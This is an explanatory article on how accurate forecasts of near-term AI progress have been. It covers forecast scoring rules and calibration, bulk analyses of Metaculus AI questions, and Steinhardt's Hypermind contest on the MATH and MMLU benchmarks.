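# How accurate have forecasts of near-term AI progress been?

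## How are forecasts about AI scored, and what counts as a lean towards pessimism?

Forecasts of near-term AI progress are numerical predictions about AI over the next few months or years, such as the top score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems) or the date on which a system first manages some feat. Since 2019, online platforms, tournaments, expert panels and surveys have gathered many such predictions. Many of the questions have now resolved, meaning that the organisers have settled the answer by criteria they published beforehand. Researchers can therefore check the forecasts in bulk instead of picking out a famous hit or miss.

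Checking many forecasts together can also show which way the forecasters erred. A pessimistic error is a forecast of slower or smaller AI progress than occurred, and an optimistic error is the reverse. The terms refer only to the speed and size of progress, so someone who dreads powerful AI and predicts that it will come slowly makes a pessimistic error if it comes sooner, even if the prediction was comforting. When errors across many questions tend to fall on the same side, the forecasts have a lean, which statisticians call bias. A reader can correct for a known lean, but if the errors have no consistent direction, a planner can only leave wider margins.

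### Who forecasts, and how many answers become one

Metaculus is an open platform where thousands of volunteers choose the questions that interest them, enter probabilities, revise them as news arrives and build up a track record. In a prediction market, traders use real or virtual money to buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a share that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 30%.

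Other organisers pick their forecasters. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They included subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical tournaments. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an invited panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts.

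AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports on a survey of 421 self-selected respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 and could skip any question. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of that window, so later respondents had information that earlier ones lacked. The choice of questions also matters. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, this survey helps to track a worldview in which automated AI research sets off a surge in capabilities. Someone with a different worldview would have chosen different questions.

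Studies mostly score one combined forecast per question. The usual way to combine answers is to take the median, or middle answer. If three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest answer were 1%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its median, which it calls the Community Prediction. Until November 2024 it also ran the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremised" the result by pushing it towards the extremes. Extremising helps when forecasters are underconfident but makes the forecast worse when they are already overconfident, as Metaculus researchers found on their worst-performing numeric questions about AI.

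Combining forecasts works because individual mistakes partly cancel. Mistakes the whole group shares don't cancel, so adding more forecasters of the same kind won't remove a lean. Adding different kinds of forecasters might help, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers, who know the subject, against superforecasters, who know forecasting, on the arrival of human-level AI.

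### Questions and scoring rules

Forecasting questions can be binary (whether something will happen by a given date), numeric (what a quantity will be), or about dates (when something will happen). For numeric and date questions, Metaculus collects a probability distribution over the possible answers. Some questions are never scored because the facts stay unclear or the wording doesn't cover what happened. If a question requires a high standard of proof, it may resolve No even though an AI system could have done the task, which makes the forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

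For binary questions the standard measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

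The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

Log score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The score differs most from the Brier score when forecasts are extreme. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong scores −4.6, one who says 99.9% and is wrong scores −6.9, and the score falls without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. For a numeric question, the score is the logarithm of the probability density at the true value, meaning how concentrated the forecaster's probability was at that exact point. Probability placed only on nearby values adds nothing to the score.

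The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give credit for near misses. Write F(y) for the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer being y or less, and x for the true value. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain the score as a sum of Brier scores. Every possible threshold y poses a binary question (will the answer be y or less?), and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

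CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

The term 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 where the threshold is at or above the true value and 0 elsewhere. A lower CRPS is better. If a forecaster spreads belief evenly between 50 and 70 on a benchmark and the true score is 75, the CRPS is 11.7 points. A forecast of exactly 60 would get 15, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the true value.

These rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring people by the probability they put on the correct answer. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, while one who lowers her answer to 5% scores 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster does better on average.

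A score alone is a poor measure of skill, because some questions are harder than others. Even a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance, but about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations. Relative scores don't help measure lean either. Metaculus publishes a Peer score that compares each person with everyone else on the same question. These scores always sum to zero, so they would not show whether the whole crowd expected too little of AI.

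### Inaccuracy, overconfidence and lean

Forecasts can miss by a wide margin, claim more certainty than they deserve, or miss mostly on one side. People confuse these faults, and a single score does not separate them. In an invented example that does, Ada and Ben each forecast the best score that any AI system will reach by the end of the year on six benchmarks, all marked out of 100. Each gives a bell-shaped distribution, which the table summarizes by its median and 80% range. The outcome percentile shows where the true value fell in the distribution, so a percentile of 72 means that the forecaster had put a 72% probability on a lower score.

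| Benchmark | True score | Ada's median (80% range) | Outcome percentile, Ada | Ben's median (80% range) | Outcome percentile, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 59 (46–72) | 62 | 70 (65–75) | 2 |
| B | 48 | 42 (29–55) | 72 | 41 (36–46) | 96 |
| C | 81 | 72 (59–85) | 81 | 90 (85–95) | 1 |
| D | 35 | 20 (7–33) | 93 | 26 (21–31) | 99 |
| E | 70 | 65 (52–78) | 69 | 76 (71–81) | 6 |
| F | 55 | 44 (31–57) | 86 | 48 (43–53) | 96 |

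Ada and Ben are about equally inaccurate. Their medians miss by an average of 8.2 and 7.7 points respectively, and their average CRPS is 5.3 and 5.6. All six of Ada's outcome percentiles lie above 50, which means she expected too little every time. Five of her six 80% ranges contain the true value, so her interval coverage, the share of ranges that do so, is close to the 80% it should be. Ben's coverage is zero, so he is badly overconfident, but he has no lean because three of his misses are too high, three are too low, and they sum to zero. The logarithmic score separates the two (−3.6 for Ada, −4.3 for Ben) because it penalizes overconfidence more than the CRPS does, but it does not show that Ada's errors are all in the same direction.

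With more questions, researchers plot the outcome percentiles as a histogram. If the forecasts are good, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the usual departures from an even spread. A U shape, with many outcomes at both ends, often means that the ranges are too narrow, as with Ben. A hump in the middle means that the ranges are too wide. A triangle, with more outcomes towards one end, means bias, as with Ada.

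A histogram can look flat even when every forecast in it is faulty. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, another's are always half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have ranges that are too wide. Over 10,000 forecasts, the pooled histogram still looks flat, and the 50% and 90% ranges contain the true value 50.9% and 89.5% of the time, respectively. The same could easily happen with AI forecasts. If forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate, say, public attention, a study that pools the two subjects may report no lean.

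Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For binary questions, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that numeric forecasts are harder to check because the strictest form of calibration is difficult to test, so analysts use weaker checks, such as how outcomes are spread across the forecast percentiles. Forecasts can pass a weak check and still be far from the strict ideal. Calibrated forecasts can also be nearly useless. For example, a forecaster who answers 30% to every question, in a set where 30% of the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely.

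Lean on binary questions needs its own measure, and the obvious one is the average of p − o, the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If a forecaster gives ten milestones a 30% chance each and six happen, events happened twice as often as forecast, and the average is −0.30. A skilled forecaster can still have a lean. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies the measure to three language models that forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. All three beat the 0.25 baseline, with Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, but their probabilities were too high by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

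But hedging also affects this average. Someone who answers 50% to every question when only 30% of the events happen will show an error of +0.20 without holding any view about the pace of AI. Most binary questions about AI ask whether some advance will arrive by a deadline. If most of those deadlines pass without the advance, forecasters who hedge towards 50% will look optimistic about AI progress.

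### Which direction is pessimistic?

On a benchmark where higher scores are better, a result above the forecast is a pessimistic error, and its outcome percentile is above 50. For dates, a pessimistic error has a percentile below 50, because the milestone came earlier than forecast. If a system reaches a milestone at the 10th percentile of the forecast, an analyst has to change the 10 to a 90 before combining it with the other results. Error rates and binary questions of the form "will no system manage this by June?" need the same conversion.

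For some quantities, it is unclear whether a higher value means more AI progress. A falling price for running a model of fixed ability is progress, but a rising cost of training the largest model may reflect better technology or only bigger budgets. Publication counts measure how active a field is. Public concern about AI can rise after a scandal and fall during a year of rapid advances. Revenue is a better measure, since customers pay for systems that work, though it also depends on prices and marketing. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent AI would be in the public mind. If all of these count as AI progress, the errors on revenue and prominence partly offset each other. It is safer to score capability separately from money and attention,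 and to decide which direction counts as progress before looking at the outcomes, because an analyst who decides afterwards has a lot of freedom to find the lean she expected.

### When to read the forecast

A Metaculus forecast can change every day until the question closes, so an analyst must choose which version to score. In a hypothetical question that is open for 100 days and resolves "yes", the crowd forecast is 40% until a laboratory publishes the decisive result on day 75, and 98% from then on. The day 25 forecast has a Brier score of 0.36 and a large pessimistic error, while the closing forecast scores 0.0004 and has almost no error. This improvement reflects the published result rather than greater forecasting skill.

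Real questions show the same effect. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a reader and the author compared scores for the platform's binary questions on all subjects. The Brier score was 0.092 for forecasts taken at resolution, but 0.126 when averaged over the whole time the questions were open. Metaculus shows the lower, better score by default. Averaging over time avoids most of the problem. In the invented example it gives 0.27, because the 40% forecast stood for three quarters of the period. Another remedy is to score every question's forecast at the same fraction of the time it was open, such as a quarter of the way through.

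Even when forecasts are scored at the same fraction of each question's duration, their horizons (the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to) can differ. A quarter of the way through, a 40-day question has 30 days left, while a four-year question still requires forecasters to predict three years of AI progress.

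## What do scorings of Metaculus questions on AI show?

Three analyses published between 2021 and 2023 scored Metaculus questions about AI in bulk. Nearly all the questions resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or within a few months after it, so the analyses mostly show how accurate Metaculus forecasts were before chatbots became widely used.

### Fewer milestones than the crowd expected

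Charles Dillon, a volunteer with the research group Rethink Priorities, published the earliest of the three in July 2021. Metaculus later recommended it as a complement to its own analysis because Dillon had looked at the direction of the errors. He collected the 259 questions that Metaculus then filed under AI and found 64 that had resolved and bore on the pace of progress: 41 binary, 16 numeric and 7 about dates. He used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that late news would not make the crowd look more accurate. Many questions had few forecasts at that point, with a median of 39 on the main site and 12 in a separate AI section.

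Six of the seven milestones in the resolved date questions came earlier than the median forecast, and five came before the 25th percentile. This is weak evidence that the community was too pessimistic, because it expected many of the milestones years later, and after only a few years the questions that have resolved are mostly the ones where the milestone came early. Dillon therefore checked how likely the community had thought each of the 41 date questions, resolved or not, was to resolve by then. Eleven had at least a 25% chance. Even if each of these had only the lowest probability in its band (25%, 50% or 75%), almost six should have resolved, and four did. Dillon thought that one of the other seven perhaps should have resolved too, which would make the shortfall smaller. The remaining 30 questions each had less than a 25% chance, and three of them resolved. That number is hard to interpret,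 because Dillon's data did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 20% chance.

The binary questions mostly asked whether some development would arrive by a deadline, typically within a few months. The community's median forecasts implied that 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did, so the forecasts were too high by an average of about 16 percentage points. If the questions were independent and the forecasts accurate, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dillon didn't trust that figure much, since a general slowdown in AI would make many of the developments miss their deadlines together. When he repeated the calculation with a more cautious forecaster, at the 25th percentile of the crowd, the chance of 11 or fewer rose to 25%. Hedging may also explain some of the excess, since the average forecast was about 43%.

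This error did not show up in the Brier score, which was 0.203, almost exactly what the same forecasts would have averaged if they had been perfectly calibrated. Someone who knew in advance that 27% of the developments would happen, and answered 27% every time, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196.

Dillon found no bias in either direction on the 16 numeric questions, with eight outcomes on the faster side of the forecast and eight on the slower side. The forecast ranges were far too narrow, however. Only two outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have fallen. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, two or fewer would fall there about once in 500 tries. Both were counts of research papers, which people can predict fairly well by continuing the trend. Some of the misses had little to do with AI research. For example, cryptocurrency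 mining pushed up the price of graphics chips, which put the outcome of one hardware question far outside the forecast. On a few other questions, nobody seemed to have attempted the task, or a system met the technical standard but its makers never submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

Dillon found weak evidence that the Metaculus community expected events sooner than they happened. His sample could have been much larger, but many AI questions were overdue for resolution. The person who wrote them told Dillon he would resolve up to 40 within weeks, but 18 months later he had not.

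### Were the forecasts better than chance?

One analysis reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Metaculus community's forecasts in one AI category and described them as close to random, since always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus replied in May 2023 with an analysis of all its resolved AI questions. These included 64 binary questions (10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users) and 88 continuous questions, its term for numeric and date questions together (13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users). Metaculus averaged each score over the time the question was open.

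| Forecast | Brier score, 64 binary questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline for continuous questions is a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range of allowed answers. Metaculus rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1 before computing the CRPS, which makes it roughly comparable to the Brier score.

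The first part of the reply was about sampling. The critics' figure of 0.237 came from only one of the several categories that contain Metaculus's AI questions, and the score across all of them was 0.207. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) had already reported nearly the same community scores in April, with 0.210 on 64 AI questions and 0.234 on the 46 in the "Artificial intelligence" category.

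Metaculus also argued that a score of 0.207 did not justify calling the community's forecasts "near chance". Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will, on average, score worse than that on questions where the chance of a Yes is between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus ran a simulation in which each of the 64 questions resolved Yes with exactly the probability the community had given it, and the community scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The actual score was therefore consistent with perfect calibration.

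This second argument is weaker than the first, because calibrated forecasts can still be almost uninformative. Grilo notes that a forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.210 by giving a 54% probability to every event that happened and 46% to every event that did not. The community scored 0.127 on Metaculus questions of all kinds, which corresponds to 64% and 36%. So the community knew something about AI, but much less than it knew about other subjects. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, which may well be true, but comparing average scores can't show whether the questions or the forecasters caused the difference.

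Another way to test the crowd's knowledge is to compare it with a simple rule, which Grilo based on the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved Yes. On 56 AI questions the rule scored 0.248, no better than always saying 50%, so the crowd was doing more than following the base rate. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records, scored 0.160 in Grilo's figures and 0.182 in the platform's own. Only a tenth of the way through each question's life, it scored 0.182 in Grilo's figures, compared with 0.226 for the community. On binary questions, at least, people with better track records seem to have known more about AI than the typical user.

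The continuous questions give stronger evidence that the crowd beat the baseline. Metaculus resampled the 88 questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that luck would make the community's score as bad as the baseline's 0.172. It also says that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on binary ones. The raw scores, 0.096 for continuous questions and 0.207 for binary ones, exaggerate the gap, because an even spread scores 0.172 on the continuous questions. The claim still holds when measured against the baselines, since the community cut the error by 44% on continuous questions and by 17% on binary ones. Many of the thresholds that go into a CRPS are also easy. A forecaster who knows only that a benchmark score won't fall by half gets credit for every threshold in the bottom half of the range.

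These scores don't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress. Metaculus did not test for such a bias, and said that too few questions had resolved since 2021 to tell whether Dillon's conclusions had changed. Its categories also included AI funding, legislation, company strategy and export bans, so a good average score across all of them would be weak evidence of how accurately forecasters predict what AI systems can do.

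### Benchmarks ran ahead while papers and computing power fell behind

The third analysis did look for bias, and found two biases in opposite directions. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) announced the resulting tournament, which opened that December with $50,000 in prizes for three rounds of questions and an essay contest. Metaculus told entrants that questions running beyond about two years would not count towards the rankings, though entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize.

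*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed, for the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions closed between four months and two years before the date they asked about, so the forecasts were not trivial.

Prieto uses "optimism" to mean expecting faster progress than occurred, whether or not that progress was welcome. He measured it by the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. He flipped the scale when a lower number meant faster progress, as with perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text). He also counted growth in share prices and in the number of papers as progress.

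Prieto found no overall bias in either direction across the 69 questions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of values departs from an expected distribution, detected no difference between the percentiles and an even spread. The result changed when he split the questions into four categories. The table shows this breakdown, based on the question-by-question figures he published with the analysis.

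| Category | Questions | Median outcome percentile | Outcomes in the top quarter of the forecast | Outcomes in the bottom quarter | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 74 | 15 | 7 | 0.79 |
| Publication counts | 17 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Computing power | 10 | 21 | 0 | 4 | −0.60 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 1.21 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference. Of the 32 benchmark results, 15 fell in the top quarter of their forecasts, compared with about eight expected from calibrated forecasts, and no outcome in the other categories did. Prieto found that the 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile did not overlap with the intervals for papers or computing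 power, and overlapped with the interval for economic indicators by only two percentage points. In a regression, all three other categories differed from benchmarks with p-values below 0.01. Both tests treat the questions as independent, although the 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates.

The benchmark errors were small, even when results fell at high percentiles of the forecasts. One question asked for the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test in which systems locate objects in photographs. The median forecast was 57.4, with half of the probability between 57.3 and 57.6, and the true score was 58.7. That result fell at the 97th percentile because forecasters were nearly certain that the best score would not change. Among the 15 benchmark results in the top quarter of the forecasts, the median forecast was never more than about 8% off. The optimistic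 errors in other categories were often much bigger. Forecasters expected 9,600 papers on natural language processing over one year, but there were 8,100. They expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but it was worth $1.05 trillion.

Prieto's notes suggest that forecasters were pessimistic on benchmarks because they seem to have read too much into months without new records. New records tend to arrive in batches, often around big conferences, so a few quiet months are weak evidence of the yearly pace. On an index of image-classification results, early forecasts were close to the eventual value, but later ones fell as months passed without a new record. On PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling the regions of an image, forecasters again settled near the existing record, and after the question closed someone beat it by a margin in line with the trend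 of several years.

Forecasts of benchmark scores tended to be too pessimistic, but there were some large exceptions. The top score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94 at all three dates, and the forecast for the last date was too high. The record on the video game Montezuma's Revenge also didn't change, remaining at 43,791 points, while the median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.5 million.

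Prieto suggests that the split may mean AI advanced surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it drew and its effects on the wider world did not keep pace, but he also gives reasons to doubt this. Several questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI work. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. The two worst misses in the computing category came from the price of graphics chips, which rose sharply because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Only two of the ten computing questions resolved above the median, and both were about the United States' share of the world's supercomputing, which is a poor measure of AI progress.

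The questions about the largest training run are more directly relevant to AI. Forecasters expected it to use about 16,200 petaFLOPS-days of computation by January 2022 and 57,300 by February 2023, and the resolved values were 13,500 and 31,700. Both forecasts were too optimistic, but they are only two forecasts of the same quantity, about a year apart.

### Accuracy, crowd size and horizon in the tournament

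The average log score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that the platform narrowly beat chance and did worse than usual despite the prize money.

The numbers are also consistent with a milder conclusion. In the discussion of the post, a Metaculus employee pointed out that the tournament questions closed unusually long before they resolved, which makes comparing closing scores unfair. He also noted that even a perfect forecast does not always beat an even spread. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will outscore a person who gives all eleven totals the same chance only two times in three, because the even spread scores better when an unlikely sum such as 2 or 12 comes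 up. The width of the allowed range also matters, since an even spread over a very wide range is easy to beat.

A few questions also strongly affect the average. Four benchmark questions scored above 5 because their forecasts put a lot of probability almost exactly on the right value. In one of them, the Montezuma's Revenge question for 2023, the median was 34 times too high, but the forecast also had a spike at the bottom of the allowed range, where the answer fell. Without those four questions, the tournament average drops to 0.37, and the other 28 benchmark questions average 0.04, barely above the score for an even spread. Removing the two questions on graphics-chip prices instead raises the tournament average to 0.93. The median score of 0.868 is a better guide than the average.

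Log scores did not correlate with the number of forecasts or forecasters on a question. A larger study of Metaculus questions had found that accuracy improves with more forecasters, but Prieto suspects that its result was skewed by how long questions had been open, since questions open longer have both more forecasters and more information. His own questions each had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and most of the benefit of adding people may come before a crowd reaches 30, so his result can't be applied to very small crowds.

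Prieto also found no clear change in accuracy with the horizon, here the time between a question's close and its resolution. He fitted a straight line to the scores, and the 95% interval for its slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. Over a year, that allows a rise or fall of about 0.7, which is as large as the average score. Accuracy could therefore be much worse at two years than at one without this analysis detecting it. The data also exclude the longest questions, which ran for more than six years and had not resolved.

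Prieto also scored an earlier series that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Of its 34 resolved questions, 23 were binary and 11 continuous. The continuous forecasts had an average log score of 1.766, well above the later tournament's average, and neither type of forecast leaned in either direction. The binary forecasts showed a faint sign of underconfidence, meaning that they were too close to 50%. Better forecasters, easier questions or luck could each explain the higher score on only 11 continuous questions.

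### Why the analyses reached different answers

Dillon found that forecasts leaned slightly optimistic on binary questions but not on numeric ones, while Prieto found that they leaned pessimistic on benchmarks and optimistic on papers and computing power. Question format explains part of the difference. Most of Dillon's binary questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, with a median horizon of 77 days, and hedging makes such forecasts more optimistic. Prieto's tournament questions all asked for a quantity, so hedging would have widened the forecast ranges without shifting them in either direction.

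The timing of the forecasts probably mattered too. Dillon used the forecast from a quarter of the way through, and Prieto used the one at the close. If forecasters lowered their expectations during quiet months, as they did on the image-classification index, the closing forecast will look more pessimistic than an early one. Nobody has rescored the tournament at the 25% mark, so it is unknown how much of the benchmark result comes from this difference in timing.

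Dillon and Prieto also defined "fast" differently. Dillon, who was interested in AI safety, put "faster progress" and "less safe" on the same side of his scale. A surge of AI safety papers would count as good for safety, and therefore slow, on his scale, but as fast on Prieto's. Dillon also had only 16 numeric questions on mixed subjects, too few to split into categories. Pessimistic errors on one subject and optimistic errors on another could have cancelled out to produce his eight-to-eight result, much as they produced Prieto's flat pooled result.

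The analyses agree better on accuracy. The crowd beat uninformed baselines but did worse on AI than on the platform's other subjects. Its numeric ranges were also too narrow, although much less so in the tournament than in Dillon's sample. In the tournament, 31 of 69 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast, close to the 34 or 35 expected from calibrated forecasts, compared with 2 of 16 in Dillon's sample. Too many of the tournament's outcomes fell in the tails, with only about 68% inside the 80% range. Prieto's published figures show 14 outcomes below the 10th percentile, twice as many as expected, and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. These figures don't support his statement that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than above it.

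This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent analyses would provide, because some questions appear in more than one analysis. Metaculus included the tournament's category in its 2023 analysis, and Dillon drew on the separate AI section of the site where the 2019–2020 series ran.

In the discussion of his post, Prieto thought it about 80% likely that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He would not assume that this would continue, because forecasters could learn from it, as he thought he had. No one appears to have published a bulk scoring of the platform's AI questions from 2024 to 2026 that would show whether it did. Metaculus's public track-record page can filter scores by category, but the latest published AI figures from it seem to be those that Grilo collected in April 2023. The *AI Benchmarks Series* announced by christian (2024) asked how capable the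 top models would be in 2025, including on technical benchmarks, the kind of question on which the tournament forecasts had been too low. Metaculus has since published scores for AI systems as forecasters, including a 2026 tournament that set 173 bots against professionals, but those scores compare the bots' skill with people's and don't test whether the crowd still underestimates AI progress.

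## Did forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expect too little of language models?

Most forecasters in two projects from 2021 and 2022 expected too little of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. A year later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and AI experts about two of the same benchmarks, among many other subjects. The superforecasters were further off than the experts.

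The two shared benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were both hard for the systems of the time. MATH contains problems from US contests for the best high-school mathematicians, and a system must work out each answer instead of picking from a list. At its release in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, while the computer science students who tried them scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high school to professional level. Guessing would score about 25%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and specialists answering in their own fields would score about 90%.

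### The 2021 contest on Hypermind

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The contest opened in August 2021, and forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later dates. Two of the benchmarks tested computer vision. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and a version of the CIFAR-10 image test measured how well systems classify pictures altered to fool them.

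Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reviewed the first set of results. The two big misses were both on language models, which did much better than forecast. The median forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the forecasters gave almost no chance to a score above 20%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%, which also fell outside their 90% range. They did better on vision. The video result was somewhat above the forecast of 73.0%, and the result on altered images was somewhat below the forecast of 70.4%. Neither was close to the middle of its distribution, but the forecasters had given both a reasonable chance.

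The MATH forecast missed by so much largely because of timing. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasts for later years are more informative because a single day affects them much less. The median forecast for June 2025 was 52%. Minerva nearly reached that three years early, and another system far exceeded it in 2023.

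Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look more certain than they were, since it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit he would have included the MMLU result in his 90% range. But he was 90% sure that 50.3% on MATH would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Its members used software without this limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

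The forecasters had little evidence, and some of it was misleading. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and the benchmark's creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger and that they expected substantial progress to need better algorithms. A reader of Steinhardt's review argued that, with so little evidence, the forecasts should have covered a wider range. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. The reader admitted making this argument only after seeing the result, but the LAMBADA figures were already public in 2021.

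Steinhardt thought the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he had no advance forecasts from researchers to check this against. He relied on his own surprise in 2021 that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and on his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the claim that experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. That may be true, but it rests mostly on one researcher's recollection of conversations.

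### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), his review of the second round, compares them with forecasts from Hypermind and Metaculus. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He had expected slightly too much on MATH and too little on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites both percentiles as another case of forecasters underestimating progress, but only his MMLU forecast was too low.

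The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were similar to Steinhardt's but a little higher, and he judged them slightly better. Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later, so its forecasters had more information, yet the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the methods behind two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, should already give about 74.2%. On MATH, Hypermind did better than Steinhardt and Metaculus, with a narrower distribution that still included the result.

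The rules of the MATH question affected whether Steinhardt's forecast was too high or too low. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The same OpenAI paper described a method that added about 10 percentage points, but it didn't count because OpenAI had used training data that the question excluded. With those points, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that runs computer code, which makes some contest problems easy because a short program can try every possible answer. That result would not have counted either, because the rules banned calculators.

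Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several ways in which systems might improve on MATH and expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers usually train bigger models on more data, which raises scores further. Both mistakes lowered his forecast, while a third raised it, because he had not considered that the next record-holder might get less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva had, as it did.

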